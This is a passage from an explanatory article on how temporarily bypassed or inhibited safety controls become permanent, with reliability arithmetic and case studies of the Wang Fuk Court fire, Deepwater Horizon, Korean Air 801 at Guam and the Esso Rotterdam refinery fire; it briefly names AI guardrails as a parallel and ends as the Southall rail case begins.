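# How temporarily disabled safety controls become permanent, and how to keep AI guardrails from going the same way

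## When does a temporarily disabled safety control count as permanent?

A safety control is a device, check, warning or rule meant to prevent harm or to reveal danger in time to act. Examples include smoke detectors, pressure relief valves, the alarms on a hospital monitor and the virus scanner on an office computer. Guardrails are safety controls on AI systems, such as content filters, prompts for a person's permission before the system acts, sandboxes that confine it, and monitors that track its behaviour. People switch safety controls off every day, usually for a good reason and for a short time, but some never come back on. At Wang Fuk Court, the Hong Kong housing estate that burned in November 2025, a shutdown of the fire protection that was meant to be short had lasted for months.

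Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the process industries (oil, gas, chemicals and similar), where engineers have long had to run dangerous equipment with some of its protections disabled. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns in its guidance on hazardous chemicals that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and that they "may tend to become permanent" unless someone sets a time limit and monitors it.

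### Why people switch controls off, and how

The plainest reason to disable a safety control is maintenance. A technician repairing a pressure sensor that can shut down a plant must first disconnect it from the shutdown system, or the repair will stop the plant. Testing causes the same problem. Some controls also have to be disabled during start-up because normal starting conditions would trigger them. For example, a device that stops a pump when the flow is low would stop it at every start, since the flow begins at zero. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines an override, bypass or inhibit as a facility to change or prevent the normal operation of a safety instrumented system, and gives start-up as its example. Such a system uses sensors, a logic unit and devices such as valves to bring a process to a safe state automatically.

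People also disable safety controls, understandably, because of false alarms and nuisance alarms, which sound when no action is needed. In the intensive care unit that *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* describes, staff can pause all alarms for up to three minutes, because turning a patient over during an examination would otherwise set them off. Some people with diabetes who wear a glucose sensor turn off every alarm overnight except the one for low blood sugar, according to the review *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit of Continuous Glucose Monitoring*. In an emergency, keeping a service running may seem more important than the check. Some firewalls from the security company Stormshield have a bypass for this purpose. It lets network traffic through without analysis when the hardware fails or loses power, as Stormshield's *Getting started*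 explains.

Six forms of switching off recur across industry and software.

| Form | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Someone deliberately stops a control from acting while the system it protects keeps running | A technician disconnects a high-pressure shutdown and the plant carries on |
| Inhibited alarm | The alarm still senses the condition but does not sound or trigger action | An operator silences a faulty tank-level alarm |
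| Suppression | An instruction stops a software tool from reporting a given warning | A comment in the code tells a checking tool to skip one line |
| Exclusion | A clause in a detection rule keeps the rule from firing in a named circumstance | A rule against bulk file copying ignores the nightly backup |
| Exemption | A named user, customer or system operates without a control that applies to others | One customer's account skips a fraud check |
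| Feature flag left off | A software switch, which turns a function on or off without a new release, keeps a check off | Engineers turn off an upload scanner during an outage and leave it off |

People in the field use these terms more loosely than the table defines them. Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* gives a single definition for bypass, override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting. *Bypassing safety controls*, from the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, applies the idea to people as well as equipment and includes deviating from a procedure or crossing a barrier.

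Alarm specialists make finer distinctions. *Terms and definitions*, from the OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial data exchange, defines shelving as a facility that lets an operator temporarily hide a nuisance alarm. The alarm stays silent until someone un-shelves it. A disabled or "out of service" alarm does not occur at all, even when the condition is present. The OPC Foundation reserves "suppressed" for an alarm that programmed logic holds back, such as a low-level alarm that would mean nothing while its plant unit is off line. The table uses "suppressed" in its software sense, which is different. These distinctions affect how each alarm comes back. Logic can release a suppressed alarm when the unit restarts, whereas a shelved alarm with no timer stays silent until a person remembers to restore it. The International Electrotechnical Commission's alarm-management standard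 (IEC, 2022) accordingly has separate clauses for shelved, out-of-service and suppressed-by-design alarms, and another for unauthorised suppression.

An exclusion or exemption leaves the control in service for everyone else, so a routine test of the control will pass even though the gap remains.

### The life of a disabled control

Disabling a safety control and properly restoring it takes five steps: giving a reason, getting authorisation, putting a compensating measure in place, setting an end date, and restoring and testing the control.

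The reason for a change and its authorisation are usually recorded on the same form. OSHA's suggested form covers the purpose of the change, its technical basis, the safety considerations, the approvals and, if the change is temporary, its duration. For disabled relief valves, AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* (2019) notes that typical company standards also require staff to tag the equipment, log the impairment and tell the facility's management.

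A compensating measure is a substitute protection used while the normal control is off, such as a fire patrol while the sprinklers are dry. It may be spare equipment or an administrative control, according to the trade site Instrumentation Tools. In practice, an administrative control means people following a procedure. IEC 61511 (current edition IEC, 2016) is the main standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Its text, reproduced in Schneider Electric's *Triconex Safety View*, allows a plant to keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough.

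The same standard requires operators to know the maximum time a device may stay in bypass. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, ties that maximum to the repair time or test interval that engineers assumed when they calculated the system's reliability. If they assumed a three-day repair, the calculated reliability no longer applies to a bypass in its third week. Many sites do not write down a limit. *Managing process changes*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reports that OSHA lists documenting time limits for temporary changes as a common area of non-compliance.

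Restoration means returning the control to service and testing that it works. The test is needed because many dangerous faults don't show when the control is simply switched back on. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a Norwegian guide to calculating the reliability of safety systems, calls these faults dormant, meaning that only a test or a real emergency reveals them. Even a test can miss them if it bypasses the faulty part. For example, a gas detector can pass a test in which a technician feeds gas through a special port, even though dirt is blocking the main ports where real gas would enter. A good restoration test therefore covers as much of the path from the hazard to the control's response as is safe.

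### What "permanent" means

A control is permanently disabled when nobody is working to restore it and its authorised time off has either run out or never had an end date. The length of the outage alone does not decide this. A fire pump that has been out for three months is still temporarily disabled if a part is on order, a patrol is in place and the completion date is still ahead. An alarm whose two-day bypass ran out last week is permanently disabled if no one has it on a list of work. Someone can still restore a permanently disabled control, but as things stand it will stay off.

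US pipeline law contains a similar definition. eCFR's *Control room management* requires operators of hazardous-liquid pipelines to identify, at least once each calendar month, any safety-related points whose alarms have been inhibited. They must also identify points that have had forced or manual values (readings or settings that someone has entered to override the live ones) for longer than the associated work required.

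In guidance from 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly advised that one way to tell maintenance from modification is to ask whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterwards. Maintenance within the permitted outage time did not need the evaluation that the regulations require for plant changes. A control that stays off after its repair is therefore a modification that was treated as maintenance, and nobody has judged whether the plant is safe to run permanently without it.

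Some equipment makes it easy to disable a safety control with no end time. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors in Improving the Safety of Clinical Alarm Systems* notes that certain patient monitors let staff pause alarms for one minute, two minutes or "infinity". If a nurse walks away during the three-minute pause in the intensive care unit, the patient goes without alarms for at most three minutes, but an infinite pause has no such limit. IEC guidance on medical alarms includes a recommendation on prohibiting one kind of untimed silencing. Kenexis says that no device in a process plant should remain in bypass indefinitely.

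Controls become permanently disabled by three routes, and the remedy differs for each.

Some controls stay off because people forget about them. The repair ends, and the person who knew about the bypass goes home or leaves the company. Nobody decided that the control should stay off, and the first person to notice would probably turn it back on. A monthly search like the one the pipeline rule requires is meant to catch these controls.

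Others are renewed, which extends the time a control may stay off. Each extension may look reasonable, for example because a part is late or the contractor needs another fortnight. The control is never overdue on paper, so finding it requires counting extensions rather than searching for expired dates. The end date that counts is the one in the original authorisation, because otherwise extensions could keep a shutdown "temporary" indefinitely. After that date, the shutdown is a long repair if someone is working on it and permanent if no one is.

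The last route is acceptance, in which everyone knows that the control is off and has come to regard that as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process normalization of deviance. AIChE describes an alumina plant where staff habitually bypassed and disabled safeguards to keep production going, which they justified by saying that the material would solidify if it stopped moving. Reminders do little here, since no one has forgotten that the control is off. Experience can even make the habit seem safe, because AIChE notes that safeguards of this kind typically face a real demand less than once a year. If the true rate is once in ten years, a control can be off for 230 days with about a 94 per cent chance that it will not be needed.

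### What time off does to reliability

Engineers describe a control by its probability of failure on demand: the chance that it will not work when something calls on it. Take a control that fails on 1 in 100 demands while in service. Now suppose that it is off for a fraction b of the year. During that fraction it fails every time, and during the rest it fails 1 time in 100, so its effective failure probability over the year is

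b + (1 − b) × 0.01

Less than four days off in a year is enough to double the original failure probability. Fourteen days off makes b equal to 14/365, or about 0.038, and raises the effective failure probability to about 0.048. The control is then nearly five times as likely to fail as specified, and four fifths of that probability comes from those 14 days. With 230 days off, b and the effective failure probability are both about 0.63. At that point the quality of the device hardly matters, because a perfect one that was off for just as long would do almost as badly.

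A compensating measure changes the result considerably. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists 1 in 10 as the typical failure probability to claim for an operator's action, and 1 in 100 as the lowest. If an operator who fails 1 time in 10 stands in for the control whenever it is off, the formula becomes b × 0.1 + (1 − b) × 0.01.

| Days off in the year | No substitute | Substitute that fails 1 time in 10 |
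|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 14 | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| 90 | 0.25 | 0.032 |
| 230 | 0.63 | 0.067 |

The right-hand column is accurate only if the substitute is as alert on day 230 as on day one. Both columns assume that emergencies are equally likely on every day of the year. The danger is smaller than the table shows if the plant is shut down while the control is off, and probably larger if the control is off because welders are at work or the process is starting up.

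The formula is a simplified form of one that reliability engineers use. SINTEF adds three contributions to the loss of a safety function: hidden failures that a test would find, failures that tests miss, and known downtime, which includes the time a control spends inhibited. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, teaching material by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the same sum. SINTEF keeps downtime separate, on the assumption that people take extra precautions when they know a control is off. It also notes that planned downtime is often the least critical part, since much testing happens while the plant is shut down. IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, has no separate formula for downtime during testing. Leaving downtime out is harmless when a control is off for a few hours a year, but if nobody restores the control, the calculation omits nearly all the risk, and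 the precautions that justified the omission may have lapsed too.

### Layers that fail together

Few dangerous systems depend on one control. OSHA describes successive lines of defence in a chemical plant. Equipment keeps the chemicals contained, and vents release them under control to a flare or scrubber. If chemicals escape, sprinklers, dikes and drains limit the damage. Emergency plans and evacuation come last. Safety engineers call these layers of protection. Adding layers makes a complete failure much less likely because, if the layers fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. If two such layers each fail 1 in 100 times they are needed, both fail together 1 in 10,000 times.

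That last condition often does not hold. Suppose both layers run through one switch, which is off for fourteen days a year. Each layer has an effective failure probability of 0.048, and squaring that gives 0.0023, or about 1 in 430. But both layers are off on the same fourteen days, leaving no protection, so the true probability that both fail is about 0.038, or 1 in 26. Squaring understates the risk by a factor of about 17. A shared power supply, water main or software service has the same effect, as does a compensating measure that relies on the supply someone has just shut off.

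Engineers call these common-cause failures. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) uses operating experience to estimate beta-factors, the share of a component's failures that also strike its duplicates. Building layers from different technologies, such as an electronic shutdown and a mechanical relief valve, makes shared failures less likely, but it doesn't protect against people disabling both. At the alumina plant, the pressure control was in manual mode, the high-pressure interlock was in bypass, and staff had disabled relief valves because the valves leaked. The three safeguards worked on different principles, but the same push to keep production moving had weakened them all before a power failure in 1999 led to an explosion that injured 29 people.

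## How did a short shutdown of fire protection last for months at Wang Fuk Court?

Wang Fuk Court is an estate of eight residential towers in Hong Kong's Tai Po district. On 26 November 2025 a fire started outside one of them, Wang Cheong House, while contractors were renovating the estate behind scaffolding and netting. It burned through seven of the eight towers over about 43 hours, killed 168 people and drove nearly 5,000 from their homes, as Cheng and Chen reported in *Tai Po fire probe*. The rooftop tanks that should have supplied the fire hoses were empty that afternoon, and the fire alarms had no power.

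Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, appointed an independent committee under a judge, David Lok, to find out why. The committee held 30 hearings, heard 80 witnesses and gathered more than a million files, according to the Information Services Department's notice *特首收到大埔火災獨立委員會報告* (2026). Its report, published on 29 October 2026, places primary responsibility on the main renovation contractor, Prestige Construction and Engineering, and the project consultant, Will Power Architects, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong leader John Lee apologises for deadly Tai Po fire* (2026). Both companies and seven people face criminal charges. The committee also found that no government department "took effective ownership" of the fire safety issues.

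The detailed history of the shutdown comes mostly from testimony in March and April 2026. Several witnesses had reason to shift blame, and they contradicted one another on some points.

### How shutdown notices work

Hong Kong allows contractors to switch off a building's fire protection for maintenance if they tell the Fire Services Department. A registered fire service contractor must file a shutdown notice when a key system will be off overnight or for more than 24 hours. Each notice lasts 14 days, after which the contractor must apply for an extension.

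*檢査、保養、改裝及修理消防裝置及設備* (2019), a letter from the Hong Kong Fire Services Department to all registered contractors, explained that the department has to know about fire equipment that does not work because it may count as a fire hazard in law. The department made the registered contractor employed by the equipment's owner responsible for notifying it, and told contractors to check that each notice came back stamped with its reference number. The stamp confirmed that the department knew about the shutdown, but not that anyone had looked at the building.

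### Eighty-five notices and no site visit

Prestige needed the rooftop tanks empty for tiling works that China Daily (2026), reporting from the hearings, described as "uncommon". The estate already had a registered contractor for its fire equipment, Victory Fire Engineering, which had seen nothing wrong with the tanks at its annual inspection in March 2025. But Prestige hired another registered firm, China Status Development and Engineering, for the shutdown notices.

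China Status filed notices for the hydrants and hose reels from 7 April 2025. A resident of Wang Tai House, another of the towers, told the committee about a notice that listed the hose-reel shutdown as 7 to 20 April, exactly one 14-day period. He received the notice in late April, according to China Daily (2026).

Whenever Prestige said it needed more time, China Status applied for an extension. China Status's director, Leung Ping-kay, testified that neither he nor any of his staff visited the estate during the shutdown, according to RTHK's *85 extensions filed for Wang Fuk fire system shutdown* (2026). Leung said he had believed Prestige was itself a registered fire service contractor. Asked why he had not questioned the reasons for the long shutdown, he said Prestige had told him "someone" would handle the matter.

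The two firms handled the extensions in a WhatsApp group whose three members were a clerk at China Status, a representative of Prestige, and Leung. The clerk posted a copy of each notice there. After the Prestige representative wrote that the work needed more time, the clerk prepared the documents for 31 October 2025 to 25 January 2026, before anyone could have known whether each extension would be necessary. Victor Dawes, the committee's lead counsel, called China Status a "rubber stamp" for Prestige, and Leung agreed.

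News reports differ on the number of applications. RTHK counted 85 extensions, and Cheng and Chen, in *Tai Po blaze*, counted 85 notices across all eight blocks, but some coverage gives 16 applications. The 85 must combine notices for different blocks, because 85 consecutive periods of 14 days would last more than three years. The 16 fits a count over time, because an unbroken shutdown from 7 April to the day of the fire, 233 days later, would take one original notice and 16 extensions. The two figures still do not match exactly, since 17 notices for each of eight blocks would make 136, not 85. Some notices may have covered more than one block, the shutdowns may have started on different dates, or some blocks may have had no valid notice for part of the time.

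On any of these counts, the 14-day limit achieved very little. An expiry date is useful because it makes someone decide again whether the control should stay off. At Wang Fuk Court, the contractor that wanted more time supplied the reason, a firm that had not seen the site signed the form, and the department took the form as its evidence. A seven-day limit would have doubled the paperwork without changing any of that. Renewal should have required a check that the applicant could fail, such as a site visit to confirm that work on the tanks was under way and that everything else still worked.

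The department could have made such a visit itself. Keung Sai-ming, one of its assistant directors, admitted that it had carried out no extra surprise inspections despite the higher risk during renovation, according to TVB News' *Wang Fuk Court fire inquiry* (2026). The department also acknowledged delays and "inadequate" safety assessments, as Chen, Cheng and Wong reported in *Day 10 of Tai Po probe*. Counting the extensions for each building in its own records would have shown that a shutdown meant to last two weeks was in its eighth month.

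### The alarms that no notice mentioned

The notices covered the hydrants and hose reels. The Standard reported that counsel for the government told the committee the notice sent to the department contained no declaration that the alarm system was off. The alarms had lost power as a side effect of draining the tanks.

The estate's property manager, ISS EastPoint, had told one of its electricians, Law Kwok-shui, to help Prestige with the draining. Law turned off the fire pumps' main switches, which also shut off the alarms. He testified that he did not know the switches controlled the alarms and would not have turned them off if he had, according to RTHK's *Worker unaware fire alarms shut along with pumps* (2026). He said he had told an ISS clerk that only a licensed fire services contractor could do such work, but went ahead because he feared punishment if he refused. The clerk said she could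 not remember whether he had consulted her. An ISS technical officer said he had not known that two of his subordinates were helping Prestige, which the judge called "strange".

The exact date of the shutdown is less clear than the dates on the notices. The Standard's *Oversight failures exposed as fire safety systems found disabled for months* reports that Dawes told the committee the fire safety system had been out of operation for more than six months. That puts the shutdown before the end of May 2025.

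The work did not require anyone to switch off the alarms. A witness from Victory Fire said that turning off the individual pump switches would have kept the alarms running, China Daily reported. Keung went further and testified that the tanks could be drained without shutting down the fire systems. Empty tanks would still have left the hoses short of water, so his point matters most for the alarms. If someone had asked in April exactly which equipment had to be off for the work, the alarms would probably have stayed on.

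Witnesses said the alarms were not working in eight blocks. Some accounts give seven, probably because only seven of the eight burned.

One switch disabled both the pumps and the alarms, which made this a common-cause failure. The hose-reel shutdown had a registered contractor, a stated reason and an end date, although that date kept changing. The alarm shutdown had none of these, and the people who caused it did not know they had, so the alarms were permanently disabled from the day Law turned off the switches.

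### How the authorised shutdown hid the other one

Victory Fire's director, Chung Kit-man, learned in October that the tanks were empty. He testified that he phoned a property officer at ISS that month, asked whether anyone had issued a shutdown notice for the tank works, and requested the documents. The officer told the committee that she did not remember the call and had not known that a key fire system was disabled, according to TVB News' *Tai Po fire inquiry* (2026).

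On 19 November, a week before the fire, Victory Fire returned to the estate for maintenance. A worker found the main switches for the pumps and alarms off at all eight blocks. His colleague Wong Kin-wa asked the management office for the shutdown notices. The staff said another fire services contractor had turned the switches off for tank repairs, but they did not produce any notice. RTHK's *Main switches at all Wang Fuk blocks were turned off* (2026) quotes Wong as saying, "The contractor should know what it is doing, so I didn't question it". Victory Fire could not finish testing the equipment it had just installed because there was no power. It did not tell any authority that the switches were off.

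Wong had asked for the right document. A notice that covered the hose reels but not the alarms would have shown him that the alarm shutdown was unauthorised. Instead, the authorised tank works gave everyone a plausible explanation for whatever they found switched off, including switches that were off at eight blocks. The remedy is to check each piece of equipment that is off against the list of equipment that someone has permission to switch off.

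Keung said that Victory Fire should have told the department, while Chung said that his company did not have enough information to file a notice. The department's 2019 letter supports Keung, since Victory Fire was the contractor responsible for the estate's fire equipment. Chung may be right that he could not have completed the form, but he could have reported that the alarms were not working even if he did not know who had switched them off or for how long.

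Commanders arriving at the estate on the day of the fire did not know which fire safety systems were disabled, as Shi reported in *Fire commanders admit to evacuation gaps with inactive alarms* (2026), even though their department had been receiving notices about the hose reels since April. Firefighters also testified that they had no official guidelines for evacuating people when alarms fail.

### Would working alarms have saved lives?

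In July 2026, a lawyer for the director of China Status argued that working alarms would not have saved lives. The judge called the comments "hardly acceptable" (Wong, 2026, *Claim that fire alarms would not have saved lives*).

The speed of the fire partly supports the lawyer's argument. The flames climbed the scaffolding netting at up to 10 metres a second, according to *It could send several hundred people to their deaths* (Apps, 2026), a detailed retelling of the committee's report. Workers had cut openings from the scaffolding into the stairwells, and smoke poured through them almost immediately. From then on, an alarm in Wang Cheong House would have sent people towards stairs they could not use.

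But the fire had been burning for some time before it reached the netting.

| Time on 26 November | What happened | Minutes until smoke filled the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 pm | A camera recorded faint smoke | 25 |
| 2.42 pm | Burning debris fell, and a man shouted about who had started the fire | 16 |
| 2.50 pm | A resident phoned the fire service | 8 |
| 2.58 pm | The netting caught fire, and flames reached the roof in under a minute | 0 |

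Those minutes would have helped only if a detector or a person had set off the alarm. The fire began outdoors, where a detector inside the building might have missed it. But people had noticed it, and some workers were taking photographs. If one of them had raised a working alarm by the time of the phone call, residents would have had about eight minutes. That is too little time to empty a tower of more than 30 storeys, but some people would have got out.

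Working alarms could have given residents of the other towers more extra time, because the fire started at Wang Cheong House and reached them later. Senior fire official Yiu Men-yeung testified that about 90 per cent of the dead were in Wang Cheong House and Wang Tai House, according to RTHK's *Various missteps led to high Wang Fuk toll* (2026). An ISS clerk said that security guards had rushed to knock on doors, which is slower than sounding an alarm in a building that tall. Alarms would therefore probably have saved some people, although the timings do not support a precise estimate of how many.

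A Chinese-language summary of the committee's report, 星島頭條's *宏福苑報告｜一文睇清報告全內容* (2026), says the fire got out of control because the fire systems were shut down during the works. That finding applies more directly to the water supply than to the alarms, since an alarm warns people but does not slow a fire. One resident told the committee that he had turned on a fire hose and no water came out. Global Times' *HKSAR housing chief resigns over deadly Wang Fuk Court fire* (2026) gives a broader version of the committee's conclusion, that unsafe materials (including netting that was not fire-retardant) and human error or negligence contributed to the rapid spread and heavy casualties. Neither summary estimates how many deaths were due to the silent alarms alone.

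### What Hong Kong plans to change

The Fire Services Department first stepped up its checks of fire equipment, particularly in buildings undergoing major maintenance. It also began testing whether the alarms in those buildings worked. Both measures took effect on 4 December 2025, as the department announced in *FSD steps up inspections and encourages industry to inspect fire service installations*. An inspector who tests a disabled alarm will find that it doesn't work, even if no one has filed a notice of the shutdown.

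Later in the hearings, the director of fire services, Andy Yeung, told the committee about changes to the notices that would make contractors justify shutdowns under tighter scrutiny. He said the department would also amend the law and supervise fire service contractors more closely (Chen and Wong, *Contractors must justify shutdowns under tighter scrutiny*).

The committee faulted the department and three other government bodies in its report, which made 120 recommendations. The government has promised to reform the regulation of fire installations. It also plans a central data system and a new way of handling complaints, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong reveals findings of probe into deadly residential fire* (2026). On 23 November 2026, Lee was still urging departments to press ahead with the reforms, according to Xinhua's *HKSAR gov't to push ahead with reforms to prevent repeat* (2026).

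Requiring a justification should help most with the first notice, when the department can ask whether the work needs the shutdown and which equipment it affects. It may help less with extensions. Prestige had a reason to offer every time, and a written justification from a firm that has not visited the site only makes the form longer unless someone checks the reason against conditions in the building.

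The inspection of the scaffolding netting shows how such a check can fail. China Daily (2026) reported evidence that, after typhoons damaged the original nets, Prestige had a subcontractor buy cheaper netting that was not fire-retardant. In late October 2025, the Housing Bureau's inspection unit told Prestige it was coming, and Prestige immediately ordered fire-retardant netting to arrive before the visit. During the visit, an inspector held a lighter to a piece of netting. It caught fire after about 15 seconds and burned for roughly 10 more until someone blew it out, yet the inspectors appear to have believed the netting was fire-retardant.

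## What do other accident investigations show about bypassed alarms and interlocks?

At Wang Fuk Court, repeated renewals of the shutdown kept the fire hoses dry, and an electrician turned off the alarms without knowing what his switches controlled. Investigators of other accidents have found controls that stayed off for quite different reasons. In some cases, they also found that the disabled control contributed less to the accident than witnesses, politicians or early news reports had said.

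### Deepwater Horizon: a bypass that managers had accepted

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and the rig sank two days later. That July, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that the crew had disabled two safety controls. Williams had survived the explosion and was suing the rig's owner, Transocean, when he testified, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010).

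One of the controls was the fire and gas alarm. Williams said he had discovered about a year earlier that it was "inhibited", so a control panel would show a problem but no general alarm would sound across the rig. He said he was told that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 am. He had complained repeatedly, he said, the last time three days before the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says*.

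Transocean replied that the rig had hundreds of fire and gas alarms, all tested, in good condition and not bypassed. It said a worker on the bridge controlled the general alarm, sounding it when necessary, because repeated false alarms make a rig less safe.

The official findings support parts of both accounts. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that several gas detectors were bypassed or inoperable at the time, and cited Williams's testimony that inhibiting some of them was standard practice. It also found that the general alarm was manual by design. A working detector set off alarms in three control rooms, where someone had to decide whether to alert everyone else. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, on the trade site gCaptain, defended inhibiting detectors in places such as welding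 shops, where smoke is normal, because the bridge could still see the detection on its panel.

On the night of the explosion, enough detectors were working for the bridge to receive several gas alarms. The crew should have sounded the general alarm once two detectors had activated, but they did not. Nobody shut down the engines, which can ignite gas. The detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes could not stop the engines automatically, and the bridge crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to stop them by hand. The Coast Guard concluded that an immediate shutdown might have avoided or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

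WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports that Williams believed a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. He may be right, and he said he had no warning of the blast. But the people who could have raised the alarm already knew about the gas. All eleven of the dead were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, and anyone on the drill floor would have learned little from an alarm that they didn't already know from the erupting mud.

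The best-known line from the hearings is about the other control. Williams said that when he put a bypassed safety device back into service, a supervisor rebuked him, saying that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass" and that this one had been off for five years. The Los Angeles Times described the device as a valve that cuts off gas at a certain pressure. The Coast Guard described it as a system that cuts electrical power when the ventilation safeguards fail, so that gas seeping into an enclosed space does not reach a live circuit. The Coast Guard's description is more reliable because it had the rig's manuals and drawings as well as the testimony. The five-year figure comes from Williams's memory of what the supervisor told him.

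Investigators thought this bypass might have let gas reach an ignition source. They could not confirm this because they never conclusively identified the source. The most likely sources were electrical equipment near the drill floor and equipment in or near the engine and switchgear rooms.

Several inspections had failed to stop these practices. Transocean cited an inspection report from a week before the disaster that listed the fire and gas detection systems as "in good condition". ProgramBusiness reported that the company also pointed to the Coast Guard's certification of the rig as compliant seven months before the blowout. But in September 2009, auditors for BP, which was leasing the rig, had found two gas detectors and seven fire detection devices out of order. They also found a panel in the drillers' cabin showing faults and an override that the driller and assistant driller on duty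 did not know about.

These results do not necessarily conflict. The crew could have repaired the faulty detectors by April, and a working detector can still be inhibited. An inspector who checks only the condition of the equipment will pass an inhibited detector. To find the inhibition, the inspector would have to check the settings or expose the detector to gas and see whether the alarm goes off.

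The Coast Guard listed the bypassed controls among the failures that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit, but said that the disaster began with the failure to prevent a blowout. If Williams's account is accurate, senior people knew the controls were off and justified leaving them off by saying the rest of the fleet did the same, which is an example of normalization of deviance.

### Guam: a temporary setting that survived a software update

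On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into the ground while approaching the airport on Guam, a US territory in the Pacific. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, including on Guam. The FAA's radar there had a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low, but it gave no alert for flight 801.

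The reason was a setting. Staff had not switched the function off, but had changed the area in which an aircraft could trigger an alert. The new area was a ring one nautical mile wide, between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, as set out in the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates US transport accidents.) If the function could otherwise have covered the whole circle out to 55 miles, the ring left it active in

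(55² − 54²) / 55² = 109 / 3,025

or about 3.6 per cent of the area. The ring was also far out to sea, where there is little ground to hit. Anyone who asked whether the system was running would still have heard, correctly, that it was.

The setting was meant to get rid of numerous nuisance alarms. Staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed to use it only until they found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement.

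| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1993 | Staff at Guam prepared the new setting |
| February 1995 | The setting went live |
| July 1995 | An evaluation of the facility recorded that the warning system was operating but inhibited |
| February 1996 | Staff prepared new software with the same setting |
| April 1996 | The new software went live |
| 6 August 1997 | Flight 801 crashed |
| 23 August 1997 | The FAA restored the warning system |

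When the aircraft crashed, the function had been inhibited for two and a half years, and the temporary agreement was more than four years old. There had been two good opportunities to reconsider it. In July 1995, evaluators recorded the problem. They also recorded that a notice had gone out to pilots, but investigators could not find one. In 1996, the new software kept the old setting. An update is a good time to check whether temporary settings are still needed, but without a record of the agreement, the people preparing the update may not have known that the setting was temporary.

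After the crash, the FAA adjusted the settings and returned the system to full operation in only 17 days. That October, the system still sounded an average of 18 nuisance alarms a day. Staff could probably have reached the same compromise years earlier, but they had agreed to wait for a better solution without setting a deadline or making a named person responsible for finding it.

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the crew. The captain did not properly brief or fly the approach, and the other two crew members did not effectively monitor him. Fatigue and the airline's poor training contributed to those failures. The board also named the inhibited warning system as a contributing factor and found the FAA's quality assurance for the system inadequate. The FAA reproduces the board's findings in *KAL801 Findings* (2022).

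### Rotterdam: a time limit with a way around it

The Esso refinery in Rotterdam had installed an expiry time that restored a control automatically, which would seem to solve the problem at Guam, but it still had a major fire on 21 August 2017. The fire broke out in a unit that converts naphtha, a product of crude oil, into other hydrocarbons. Six furnaces there heat the liquid as it flows through tubes, according to the Dutch public prosecutor's *Feitenrelaas bij persbericht* (Openbaar Ministerie, 2023).

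The flowing liquid carries heat away from the tubes. If it stops while the burners are lit, the tubes overheat and can burst, so the furnace had an interlock that shut off the burner gas when the flow fell too low. Operators sometimes needed to bypass the interlock, and the company knew this was dangerous. Several years before the fire, the company programmed timers that cancelled a bypass after five minutes of low flow.

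But the company left the old bypass switches, which had no timer, in place beside the equipment. Operators thought five minutes was too short for their work, so they routinely used the old switches and skipped the procedure for authorising a bypass. AIChE's *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), a one-page safety bulletin for plant workers, reports that the interlock was in manual bypass when the flow stopped and the burners kept firing. A tube ruptured, and more than 100 tonnes of flammable liquid escaped and burned in the furnace. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was out of service for about a year.

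Each bypass may have been short, but for years operators could bypass the interlock without a time limit, and the timers did not prevent this. The timers may even have made the risk harder to see, because anyone reviewing the shutdown system's programming would have found a sensible five-minute limit. A reviewer would have had to go to the furnace or ask the operators how they worked to learn that the limit rarely applied.

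After the fire, the refinery's technical staff studied the timers and concluded that five minutes was enough. They should have done that study with the operators when they introduced the timers. A demonstration might have persuaded the operators if they were wrong, and if they were right, the company could have set a safe limit that the operators would follow. The refinery also changed its untimed bypass switches to require a supervisor's key. The key restricts who can start a bypass but does not end it, so a supervisor who forgets can still leave the interlock off.

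Engineers disagree about whether operators should have had a bypass. The Institution of Chemical Engineers concluded that nobody should remove a safety-critical trip of this kind except for maintenance or testing, however inconvenient the trip is. AIChE accepts that starting a furnace may require a bypass and recommends a timer for it. The stricter rule is simpler to enforce, but it works only if the plant can start with the interlock in service. Otherwise operators will need some way around the interlock, and at Rotterdam they preferred the method with the fewest limits.

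The bypass was one of several causes. IChemE also lists poor communication about a standby pump's maintenance status and inadequate monitoring of abnormal operation. SINTEF's *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics* reports the Dutch Safety Board's general conclusion that the installation's design was "not inherently safe". It also notes that operators faced a flood of high-priority alarms during the incident, far more than the industry generally accepts even in abnormal conditions.

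### Southall: a rule that let the train run

Operators in the Rotterdam case bypassed the company's procedure, but at Southall in west London the rules allowed a passenger train to run without its warning system. On 19 September 1997 the train, an express from Swansea to London, hit a freight train crossing its path, killing seven people.

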